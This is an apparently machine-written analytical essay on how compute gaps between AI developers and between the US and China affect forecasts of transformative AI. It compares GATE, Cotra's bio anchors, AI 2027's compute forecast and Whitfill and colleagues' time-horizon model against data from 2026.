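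In the model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what AI can do. It starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, and full automation requires 10³⁶·⁵ by default. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and with the default settings this share does not rise until effective compute passes about 4 × 10³⁰ operations. Each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points. Partway through automation, a project with a tenth of the largest project's compute could therefore automate a share of tasks about 15 percentage points smaller.

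A weaker model can make up for some of this by working longer on each task. In *GATE*, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to run a model can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit. A follower could match the leader this way on a few important tasks, but each would take a hundred times as much compute to run, so a developer short of chips could hardly do it across a whole economy.

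The planner adds all the effective compute the world uses for training to a single run that keeps growing, with each year's compute counted at that year's software efficiency. No real project has the world's entire training compute, and in 2024 OpenAI used less than a tenth of its own R&D compute for final training runs. The model could represent a developer by its fraction of world training compute and a country by its share of world output, but the published version does neither.

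The GATE paper acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between AI companies, including their decisions to release or hold back new capabilities. Rivals appear only indirectly, through an optional setting that reduces the returns the planner expects from research, because some of the benefits of a discovery go to competitors and the wider economy. The default reduction is a factor of eight. Users can also cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation. Such a cap could represent a world in which the leader has less compute, but not one with both a leader and a follower.

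Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reports that the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions. The developers advise against treating this as a precise prediction. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, almost $20 trillion a year. A later Epoch AI article compares the model's optimal investment for 2025, $25 trillion, with the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. This fiftyfold difference is larger than the compute gap between the leading American and Chinese developers. In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI wrote that the model still needed calibration against real data.

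### The size of the effect beside other uncertainties

A tenfold cut in compute delays transformative AI as much as a tenfold increase in the compute it requires, because the date depends only on the ratio between the two. This makes it easy to compare a compute gap with the uncertainty about the requirement. At Cotra's rates after 2025, each order of magnitude in either quantity moves the date by about three years. Her distribution for the requirement covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, or about 60 years. GATE allows a narrower range, from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, which is eight orders of magnitude, or 23 years at the same rates.

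GATE's central value and range for the compute requirement come from Cotra's report, and Davidson's model builds on the same framework, so the three models do not provide independent evidence about that requirement. If the anchors are misleading, all three are wrong in the same direction.

The compute requirement may affect the median date less than these ranges suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network that must plan hours to days ahead barely changes the forecast. This makes the median less sensitive to the choice of anchors, but does not show that it is right. Cotra set the weights by judgment, and nobody has yet trained a system that could confirm them.

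The retrospective attributes most of the forecast's error to software instead. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, a tripling each year. With hardware and spending included, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 they had expected. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, roughly twelve orders of magnitude below the forecast's requirement for transformative AI. Growth of that size takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the measured one. An error in one growth rate moved the date by a decade, several times as much as a tenfold compute gap would.

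Cotra based her software estimate mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve a narrow, well-defined task more easily than a general ability. This argument was reasonable, but later research contradicted it, finding much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research" on this part of the model.

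The table gives the delay from a tenfold cut at each set of growth rates:

| Growth rates | Effective compute per year | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, software no longer improving | 1.3× | 9.2 years |
| Cotra, spending at its ceiling | 1.7× | 4.3 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.0× | 3.4 years |
| Cotra, after 2025 | 2.2× | 2.9 years |
| GATE's starting rates, without growth in spending | 2.7× | 2.4 years |
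| Expected by Cotra and Davidson, according to Astral Codex Ten | 3.6× | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 10.7× | 1.0 year |

Astral Codex Ten's rate for Cotra is higher than the rate her settings imply for the years after 2025. The GATE row uses the model's starting rates of 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. Growing investment by GATE's planner would shorten the delay in that row, though limits on hardware and software would eventually lengthen it.

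### How the dates have changed

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050, her estimate two years earlier, to 2040. She gave a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons for the change were that AI had progressed surprisingly fast, that training on short tasks might be enough, and that systems less capable than she had first required might be transformative. None of these reasons concerns how compute is divided among developers.

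According to Astral Codex Ten, adding Davidson's feedback from AI to research moved the median date in Cotra's model from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model, which moved the date to 2030. At those rates, a leading project with a tenth of the assumed compute would reach the milestone around 2031.

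## AI 2027: a forecast that gave each lab and country its share

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, describes competing AI projects, whereas Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI each modeled a single project. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its AI research during 2027, with a Chinese national project a few months behind. One of the supplements estimates how much compute each leading lab and country will have.

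*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projects that the world's AI compute will grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, a growth rate of 2.25 times a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. The two or three largest AI companies each end up with 15% to 20% of the total. China's share stays near 12%, but most of it goes to one national effort.

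The table gives some of the projected shares of world compute in use for frontier AI. Dean casts OpenAI as the leader for illustration.

| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google's frontier AI work | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Meta's frontier AI work | 4% | 6% |
| China's frontier AI work | 2% to 3% | 12% |

AI 2027 predicts that the compute gap between the United States and China will barely change, but that the gap between their largest projects will shrink a great deal. In 2024, OpenAI had at least five times as much compute as DeepSeek, which had at most 1% of the world's total. By the end of 2027, the leading US project is forecast to have only 1.7 times as much as the Chinese national project.

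### How much of the leader's growth comes from its share

Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold, as the world's stock grows about tenfold and the company's share of it grows about fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, the growing share accounts for ln(4) / ln(40), or about 38%, of the company's growth.

AI 2027 is slightly inconsistent about how fast this share grows. One passage has it tripling, which would bring it to 32% of the total. The forecast puts yearly growth at 1.5-fold in one place and 1.4-fold in another, which would bring the share to 33% or 29%. A third is probably a safer figure than three-eighths.

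If the leader's share stayed constant, its compute would grow only as fast as the world's. A 40-fold increase from the end of 2024 would then take four and a half years instead of three, and the leader would not reach its forecast December 2027 level until mid-2029.

The delay to a given capability would be shorter, because software also improves. If software efficiency grew by the illustrative 3.5-fold a year, a leader with a quarter of the projected compute would be about eight months late. OpenBrain's AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, when the company's share has only about tripled, so that milestone would come about six months late. Both estimates are somewhat low, because a company with fewer chips would also find better methods more slowly.

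The leader's share cannot keep rising at this pace for long, and Dean expects growth in chip production to slow after 2027, from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Forecasters who expect transformative AI in the mid-2030s therefore cannot assume that the leader's compute will keep growing at its 2025 to 2027 pace.

### From shares to the story

The shares determine the size of OpenBrain's training runs:

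| Model | Training period | World compute (H100 equivalents) | OpenBrain's share | Part used for training | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 10²⁸ more |
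| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 10²⁸ more |

For Agent-1, OpenBrain's 9% share of 18 million H100 equivalents is 1.6 million, and 40% of that is about 650,000. Running for eight months at 30% of their rated speed, these chips perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If OpenBrain's share had stayed at 6%, the run for Agent-2 would have been less than half as large.

Dean also expects the leader to use its chips differently. The share of its compute used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while the share used for serving customers falls from 33% to 13%. The compute for experiments grows more than 500-fold, from 10,000 H100 equivalents to about 5 million. Reallocation accounts for a factor of nine in that growth, more than the company's rising share of the world's compute contributes. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and it is much more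 speculative than the estimates of chip production.

The scenario's dates do not depend closely on any of these numbers. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the team did much of the compute forecast early and could adjust it without changing the story much. The date for superhuman coding came largely from extrapolating METR's time horizons. To date the later milestones, up to superintelligence, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each one and divided by the speed-up from AI. They left out growth in compute during this period, although Dean forecast that the leader's compute would double during 2027.

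The compute shares matter more to the race with China. China is well behind in early 2027, when it steals the weights of OpenBrain's model. The theft brings it within a few months of the leader, but it still has fewer chips for running experiments and copies of the model.

A lag of a few months is large in this scenario because progress is so fast. According to Dean, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research tenfold in the second quarter of 2027 and 50-fold in the third. A rival three months behind would therefore do research at a fifth of the leader's speed. The size of the lead also matters for the scenario's two endings, one of which has the leader slow down.

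### "Why America Wins"

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, replied in a post titled *Why America Wins* that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". The group estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expects these shares to change little through 2027.

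AI 2027 uses spending to argue that the ratio of Chinese to American compute will stay stable. Chinese companies were reportedly spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and AI 2027 estimates that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. A quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys about a sixth as much compute, which is close to the existing ratio of one to five.

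The United States' fivefold compute advantage over China gives it only a small lead in the scenario, because American chips are spread over many companies and uses. AI 2027 assumes that China starts to pool its compute in 2026 and soon has 10% of the world's total in one project. The leading American company has 15% to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much.

At the illustrative rates used earlier, an advantage of that size would mean a lag of two to three months, and a fivefold gap between projects would mean a lag of seven months. AI 2027 forecasts a lag of three to six months through 2028, so part of it must come from something other than chips, such as American secrecy or China's late start. AI 2027 describes its assumptions as generous to China, because in its scenario China pools most of its compute quickly while American companies barely merge and Washington enforces its controls poorly.

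In the post, the authors also doubt that Chinese researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, because methods leak quickly between countries, American labs are probably ahead in methods anyway, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. To support the last point, they cite their takeoff model, in which a talent pool a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. They write that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on that scale.

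This last step seems too quick. If research speed rises with a constant power of the talent pool, the same figures imply that doubling the talent makes research 1.4 times as fast and quadrupling it makes research 1.9 times as fast. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab gains about the same 1.9-fold speed-up from having 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. The comparison is generous to China, because the thousandfold workforce behind these figures was better as well as larger, and the authors granted China's talent advantage only for the sake of argument. But if China did have four times the talent, it could offset much of a 3.5-fold compute advantage.

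### The forecast against the data from 2026

Dean's estimates for the leading American lab have held up well so far. His forecast for China's share was probably a little high, and the one for xAI was far too high.

| | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Leader's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | About 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
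| Yearly growth of world compute | 2.25× | About 3× in 2025 |
| Yearly growth of leader's compute | 3.4× | About 4× (OpenAI) |
| xAI's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.5 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

The measured figures are from Epoch AI. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, the leader's share grows by a third each year, a little less than Dean projected. The leader has kept up with the forecast because the world's compute has grown faster than expected.

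Dean's 12% for China includes smuggled and rented chips, while Epoch AI's 5% covers chips that Chinese companies legally own, so the two figures are not comparable. Pilz and Khan's US-to-China ratio of about 8 to 1, which counts compute by who uses it, would put China near 10% if the two countries together used about 90% of the world's compute.

Chinese developers were still training their models separately in 2026, so the pooling the scenario assumed has not happened on anything like that scale. Pooling still matters for forecasts, however. By Pilz and Khan's figures, the top five Chinese developers together have about 650,000 B300-equivalents, nearly half the average for a top-five American developer. If they merged, the gap between the largest Chinese project and a typical leading American one would fall from tenfold to about twofold, much as the scenario assumed. At the illustrative rates,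 the lag would fall from ten months to three.

Even without a merger, the measured lag of four to nine months has not been far from the forecast of three to six.

The forecast did worse on the race among American companies. The scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the forecasters could have foreseen a close race if they had guessed that compute would not be very concentrated.

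Dean's own shares, 20% of the world's compute for OpenAI and 16% for Google, give OpenAI a lead of only one month under the lag formula. The authors had started writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed clearly ahead, and found it hard to change the number of leading companies once they had built the story around a single leader.

The grading exercise also suggests that the scenario's compute forecast was not its main error. By early 2026, compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The authors' best guess, about which they were very unsure, was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Across all their quantitative measures, progress was only about 65% as fast as predicted. The authors write that most of their uncertainty about dates comes from how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

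At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of over the course of 2027. The expected slowdown in the growth of training compute and the number of researchers would delay it by roughly a further six months to a year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Removing the rise in the leader's share causes a similar delay, although that estimate doesn't include the slower growth in researchers.

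### Huawei's systems

Some readers objected that Dean had neglected Chinese chip production. A week after *AI 2027* came out, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, a system that connects 384 of its Ascend chips closely enough for them to work on one large model together. Such systems matter because the scenario's takeoff relies on large reasoning models that run fast.

The objection was partly right. Dean's section on production covers TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and the Korean and American makers of high-bandwidth memory. Dean discusses Chinese production only later, when estimating who will own the chips, and expects China to make large quantities of chips about three years behind Nvidia's.

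One of the authors replied that the forecast of China's share had already counted domestic production, smuggled chips and legal imports. CloudMatrix also made little difference, because it was only about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies could buy, and those companies were investing four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. *Why America Wins* adds that Huawei's system needed about twice the chip area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's for the same performance, even with processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Chinese-made parts could make it even less efficient.

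Later evidence supports the reply. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in December 2025 that Huawei's next chip would be less powerful than its best existing one, according to the company's own plans. The best American chips were already about five times as powerful as Huawei's best.

### Whether China could overtake after 2030

In the same reply, the author gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, in both compute and the capabilities of its best models. By then China might have its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and currently come only from the Dutch company ASML. The United States might also run short of electricity, which the author did not expect to happen in China.

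In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's confidence in an American lead depends on the critical period falling in 2027 and 2028. If Washington keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, the project thinks the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030, and China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s.

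Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later project about Europe's place in AI, extends the forecast to 2031. It draws heavily on Dean's work but assumes slower growth, mainly because there are too few EUV machines. It projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 gigawatts of power at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. China's share rises from 11% to 15%, while the United States ends up with a little under 70%.

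These projections make the concern about electricity more plausible. Dean expected AI in the United States to use about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2027, less than 4% of the country's generating capacity. Europe 2031's figures imply about 250 gigawatts in 2031, nearly a fifth of that capacity. China has an advantage in energy, and TIME reports that this could be critical if it gets more chips.

Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's computing power, because its chips do less computation with the same electricity. Europe 2031 puts China's present share at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100 equivalents. The report's projections for 2031 imply an American advantage of less than 5 to 1 in power. If Chinese chips remained as inefficient as they are now, the advantage in computing operations would be about 11 to 1.

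None of these projections shows China overtaking the US by 2031. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the AI Futures Project's own shares, in which the gap narrows from about 8 to 1 in 2026 to about 5 to 1 at the end of the decade. At that rate, China would not catch up until the mid-2040s. If the trend in Rhodium Group's projection most favorable to China continued, the gap would close around 2034. To overtake sooner, China would need something these trends do not include, such as a breakthrough in EUV lithography.

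### What today's gap says about later dates

Today's compute gap is a good guide to who will lead in 2027 but a poor one for the mid-2030s, because nearly all the chips in use by then have yet to be made. If the world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year, today's chips will make up 9% of it in three years and less than 2% in five. Slower growth would leave them a larger share, but Dean assumes chips last only about four years. The gap will persist only if its causes do, including export controls, American spending and China's difficulties in making chips.

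Some of these causes can change quickly. By IFP's estimates, a single export decision could greatly change the American advantage in newly acquired compute. But the current leaders may be able to turn their advantage into revenue, better methods and more chips, so an early lead could still affect who is ahead in 2035.

AI 2027's authors have moved their dates toward the period they are least sure about. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median date of about 2030 for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that his own was 2034 or 2035. The United States would probably still have several times as much compute as China in 2030, but by 2034 or 2035 the outcome would depend much more on how well China had learned to make chips.

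If China did overtake the United States, its progress would matter for when transformative AI first arrives, as well as for who develops it first. The largest project might then be Chinese, and a forecast based only on American labs' compute could put the arrival date too late.

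## A model in which capability growth follows compute growth

Forecasters who extend METR's time-horizon trend, as the AI 2027 team did to forecast superhuman coding, assume that compute will keep growing as fast as it did while METR collected its data. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues replaced this assumption with a model that links time-horizon growth to compute growth. They built it to study slowdowns, but it also gives a separate estimate of how far a follower with less compute would trail the leader.

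METR measures a task's length by how long skilled professionals take to do it. It fits a curve to each AI agent's results, which gives the agent's chance of success at every task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it has an 80% chance. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

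### From compute to longer tasks

The model has two equations. In the first, time horizon depends only on effective compute:

**time horizon = F(A × C)**

C is training compute, A is software efficiency, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation adapts a standard economic model of research to describe how software efficiency improves:

**growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β**

E is the compute used for experiments, and more of it means faster progress. Dividing by A^β reflects that improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress is limited by the supply of chips for experiments, not labor. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AIs doing research improve AI faster and faster without more chips. Whether AI labor can make up for a shortage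 of compute is disputed, and Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption contestable.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate, where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If software efficiency grows more slowly than this, E^λ outgrows A^β and software growth speeds up; the reverse happens if it grows faster. Compute now grows so quickly that software growth closes half of any gap from its settled rate in only a few months.

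If labs also split their R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate, and effective compute grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as either. Time horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that means each doubling of effective compute must have lengthened the time horizon by the same factor. The exponent that describes this is the elasticity, written here as γ. The result is

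**growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute**

where all growth rates are logarithmic. Because γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. A doubling time of seven months would become 14 months.

The published constants are reasonably consistent with OpenAI's record. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 from open-weight models, and take a λ/β of 0.95 from separate research on OpenAI. These values imply that time horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as R&D compute. Whitfill and colleagues also used tax filings and Epoch AI's data to reconstruct OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizons of OpenAI's models. The constants are uncertain enough that the agreement could be partly due to chance.

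### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the elasticity is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points and got an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that the points for each family and benchmark lay exactly on a line with that slope.

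The points level off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest version had relatively little text for its size. Correcting for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss raised the R² to 0.949.

This is weaker support than the high figures suggest, because there were only two model families and the authors inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's time horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

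The test also covers only the first equation, so it provides no evidence that experiment compute drives software progress. The halving result depends on that assumption. If software instead kept improving at its present pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to doubt that the elasticity stays constant. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian reanalyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without this assumption. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 came out in 2024, when a leading model such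 as GPT-4o had a time horizon of about six minutes. An elasticity measured on models of that generation may partly reflect the easier gains below 30 minutes and be too high for tasks that take days.

### Forecasts from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep increasing as it had since 2018. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

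The slowdown delays long tasks much more than short ones. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

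Harder milestones need more doublings, so more of those doublings fall in the slow years after 2028. A milestone that AI reaches before the slowdown is not delayed. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how close AI already is to the milestone.

The last row uses a curve that allows the elasticity to fall as compute grows, as a check on diminishing returns. The curve fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and the elasticity does fall. If that pattern holds for frontier models, the delays in the first three rows are too short.

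A second check adds human researchers to the equation for software progress. Labor gets about two-thirds of the weight in research, and OpenAI's staff is assumed to keep growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small mainly because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. The number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human ones, so the check does not show that labor in general matters little.

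### Why compute growth might slow

OpenAI's projections could be wrong, but there are also broader reasons to expect a slowdown. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that investors will not pay for an enormous expansion all at once, because they do not know what it would earn. They would rather expand in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold, and see how the resulting products sell before paying for the next step. But each step takes longer than the last:

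| What the next expansion requires | Investment by the lab | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
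| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

By this estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

Epoch AI is more confident about the effect's direction than its size. Some projects take much less than the typical one to two years. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a huge expansion up front. Training runs could also keep growing fivefold a year for a year or two after growth in total compute slowed, if labs gave them a larger share of their chips.

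### The forecasts against 2026

Spending had not slowed by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent more on compute than in all of 2025. Anthropic could avoid some of the lead times for new construction by renting an existing data center from xAI.

However, the constraints in Epoch AI's table seem to be appearing, since CNAS found that chip production already limits the growth of AI compute. This is a reason to take the predicted slowdown seriously even though spending is still rising quickly. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast has not yet been tested on this point, because OpenAI's projections imply little slowdown before 2028.

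Progress in 2026 was faster than either the model or the old trend implied. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the 2019–2025 trend would bring the longest 50% time horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

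A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so reaching tasks of that length takes two more doublings. If doublings continue every 3.6 months, AI will complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability around mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. A slowdown in 2028 would then delay only harder milestones.

#### How reliable the new doubling time is

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It included only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. The November results use a new set with longer tasks.

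Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to METR's analysis and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date of a milestone by about four months at a 3.6-month doubling time.

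A larger question is whether METR's tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap would take five doublings, or 18 months even at the faster pace, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that from June to October. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real research. AI may therefore complete one-month tasks on METR's test well before it can take over a month of ordinary research.

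#### Whether compute explains the acceleration

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons could double every 3.6 months only if compute growth also accelerated. With their constants, R&D compute would have to grow almost 14-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its R&D compute probably grew more slowly, so something other than compute growth must have lengthened time horizons.

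Much of the acceleration probably came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Labs have spent heavily on it since the first reasoning models of 2024. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work. The gain from reinforcement learning could also fade, because the compute used for it can grow faster than total compute only until it makes up a large share of the total.

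AI research assistants are the other likely cause. They were the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The interval for that speed-up is wide: *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports about 1.3-fold to threefold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But AI assistants cannot explain the whole change in the trend, since time horizons were already doubling about every three months in 2024 and 2025, when AI did much less of the research.

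If reinforcement learning was the main cause, the model could become accurate again once its gains run out, though from a higher starting point. If AI assistants come to drive progress, slower compute growth would delay the leader less than the model predicts.

### A steady tenfold gap

The following calculation applies Whitfill and colleagues' model to competing developers, which they did not do. It uses their constants and assumes that the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute for both training and experiments.

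If the follower gets every new method immediately, its software is as efficient as the leader's and its effective compute is a tenth of the leader's. Its time horizon is then shorter by a factor of 10^0.454, or about 2.8, which is about 1.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the follower trails by about 11 months.

If the developers share no methods, and each developer's software progress depends only on its own compute, the follower's software is also less efficient, by a factor of 10^0.95, or 8.9. Its effective compute is 89 times smaller, and its time horizon is 7.7 times shorter. The follower is therefore 2.9 doublings, or about 21 months, behind.

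The lags are shorter with more recent doubling times:

| Doubling time of time horizons | Lag, methods shared | Lag, no methods shared |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend from 2019 to 2025) | 11 months | 21 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6 months | 13 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 4 months | 9 months |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 5 months | 11 months |

The recent estimates of China's lag, mostly four to nine months, are closer to the lags with shared methods. But the shorter lags in the table depend on why time horizons began to grow faster.

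In the shared case, a five-month lag means effective compute is growing about 160-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, software efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold, which is within Ho's interval of 2 to 50 but well above the best guess of 10. Alternatively, each doubling of effective compute may now lengthen time horizons more than it used to, for example because reinforcement learning especially helps with long tasks. The same tenfold gap would then separate the two developers' time horizons by more doublings, but each doubling would take less time, so the lag would still be about 11 months.

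The 11-month figure is hard to believe if the leader and follower share no methods. The follower then repeats the leader's history, and its lag is the time its compute takes to grow tenfold. If its compute grows fourfold a year, the lag is 20 months, however quickly time horizons double. A lag of 11 months would require compute to grow 14-fold a year, the same rate that the acceleration would require.

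The unshared case would also apply if the leader had only a tenth of its present compute and no one else had more than that. The leader would have nobody ahead to learn from, so in this model every milestone would first arrive about 20 months later. That delay is nearly twice the 11-month lag of a follower that could learn from a better-equipped leader.

### A constant gap and a widening gap

A constant gap shifts the follower's curve to the right without changing its shape. On a logarithmic chart, the two developers' time horizons are parallel lines because they double at the same rate.

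The lag is longer when compute grows more slowly for both leader and follower. If compute growth halved for everyone, time horizons in the model would double every 14 months instead of every seven. The lag from a tenfold compute gap would rise from 11 months to 21 if methods were shared, and from 21 months to 41 if they were not. A general slowdown would therefore delay the first arrival and lengthen the wait for followers.

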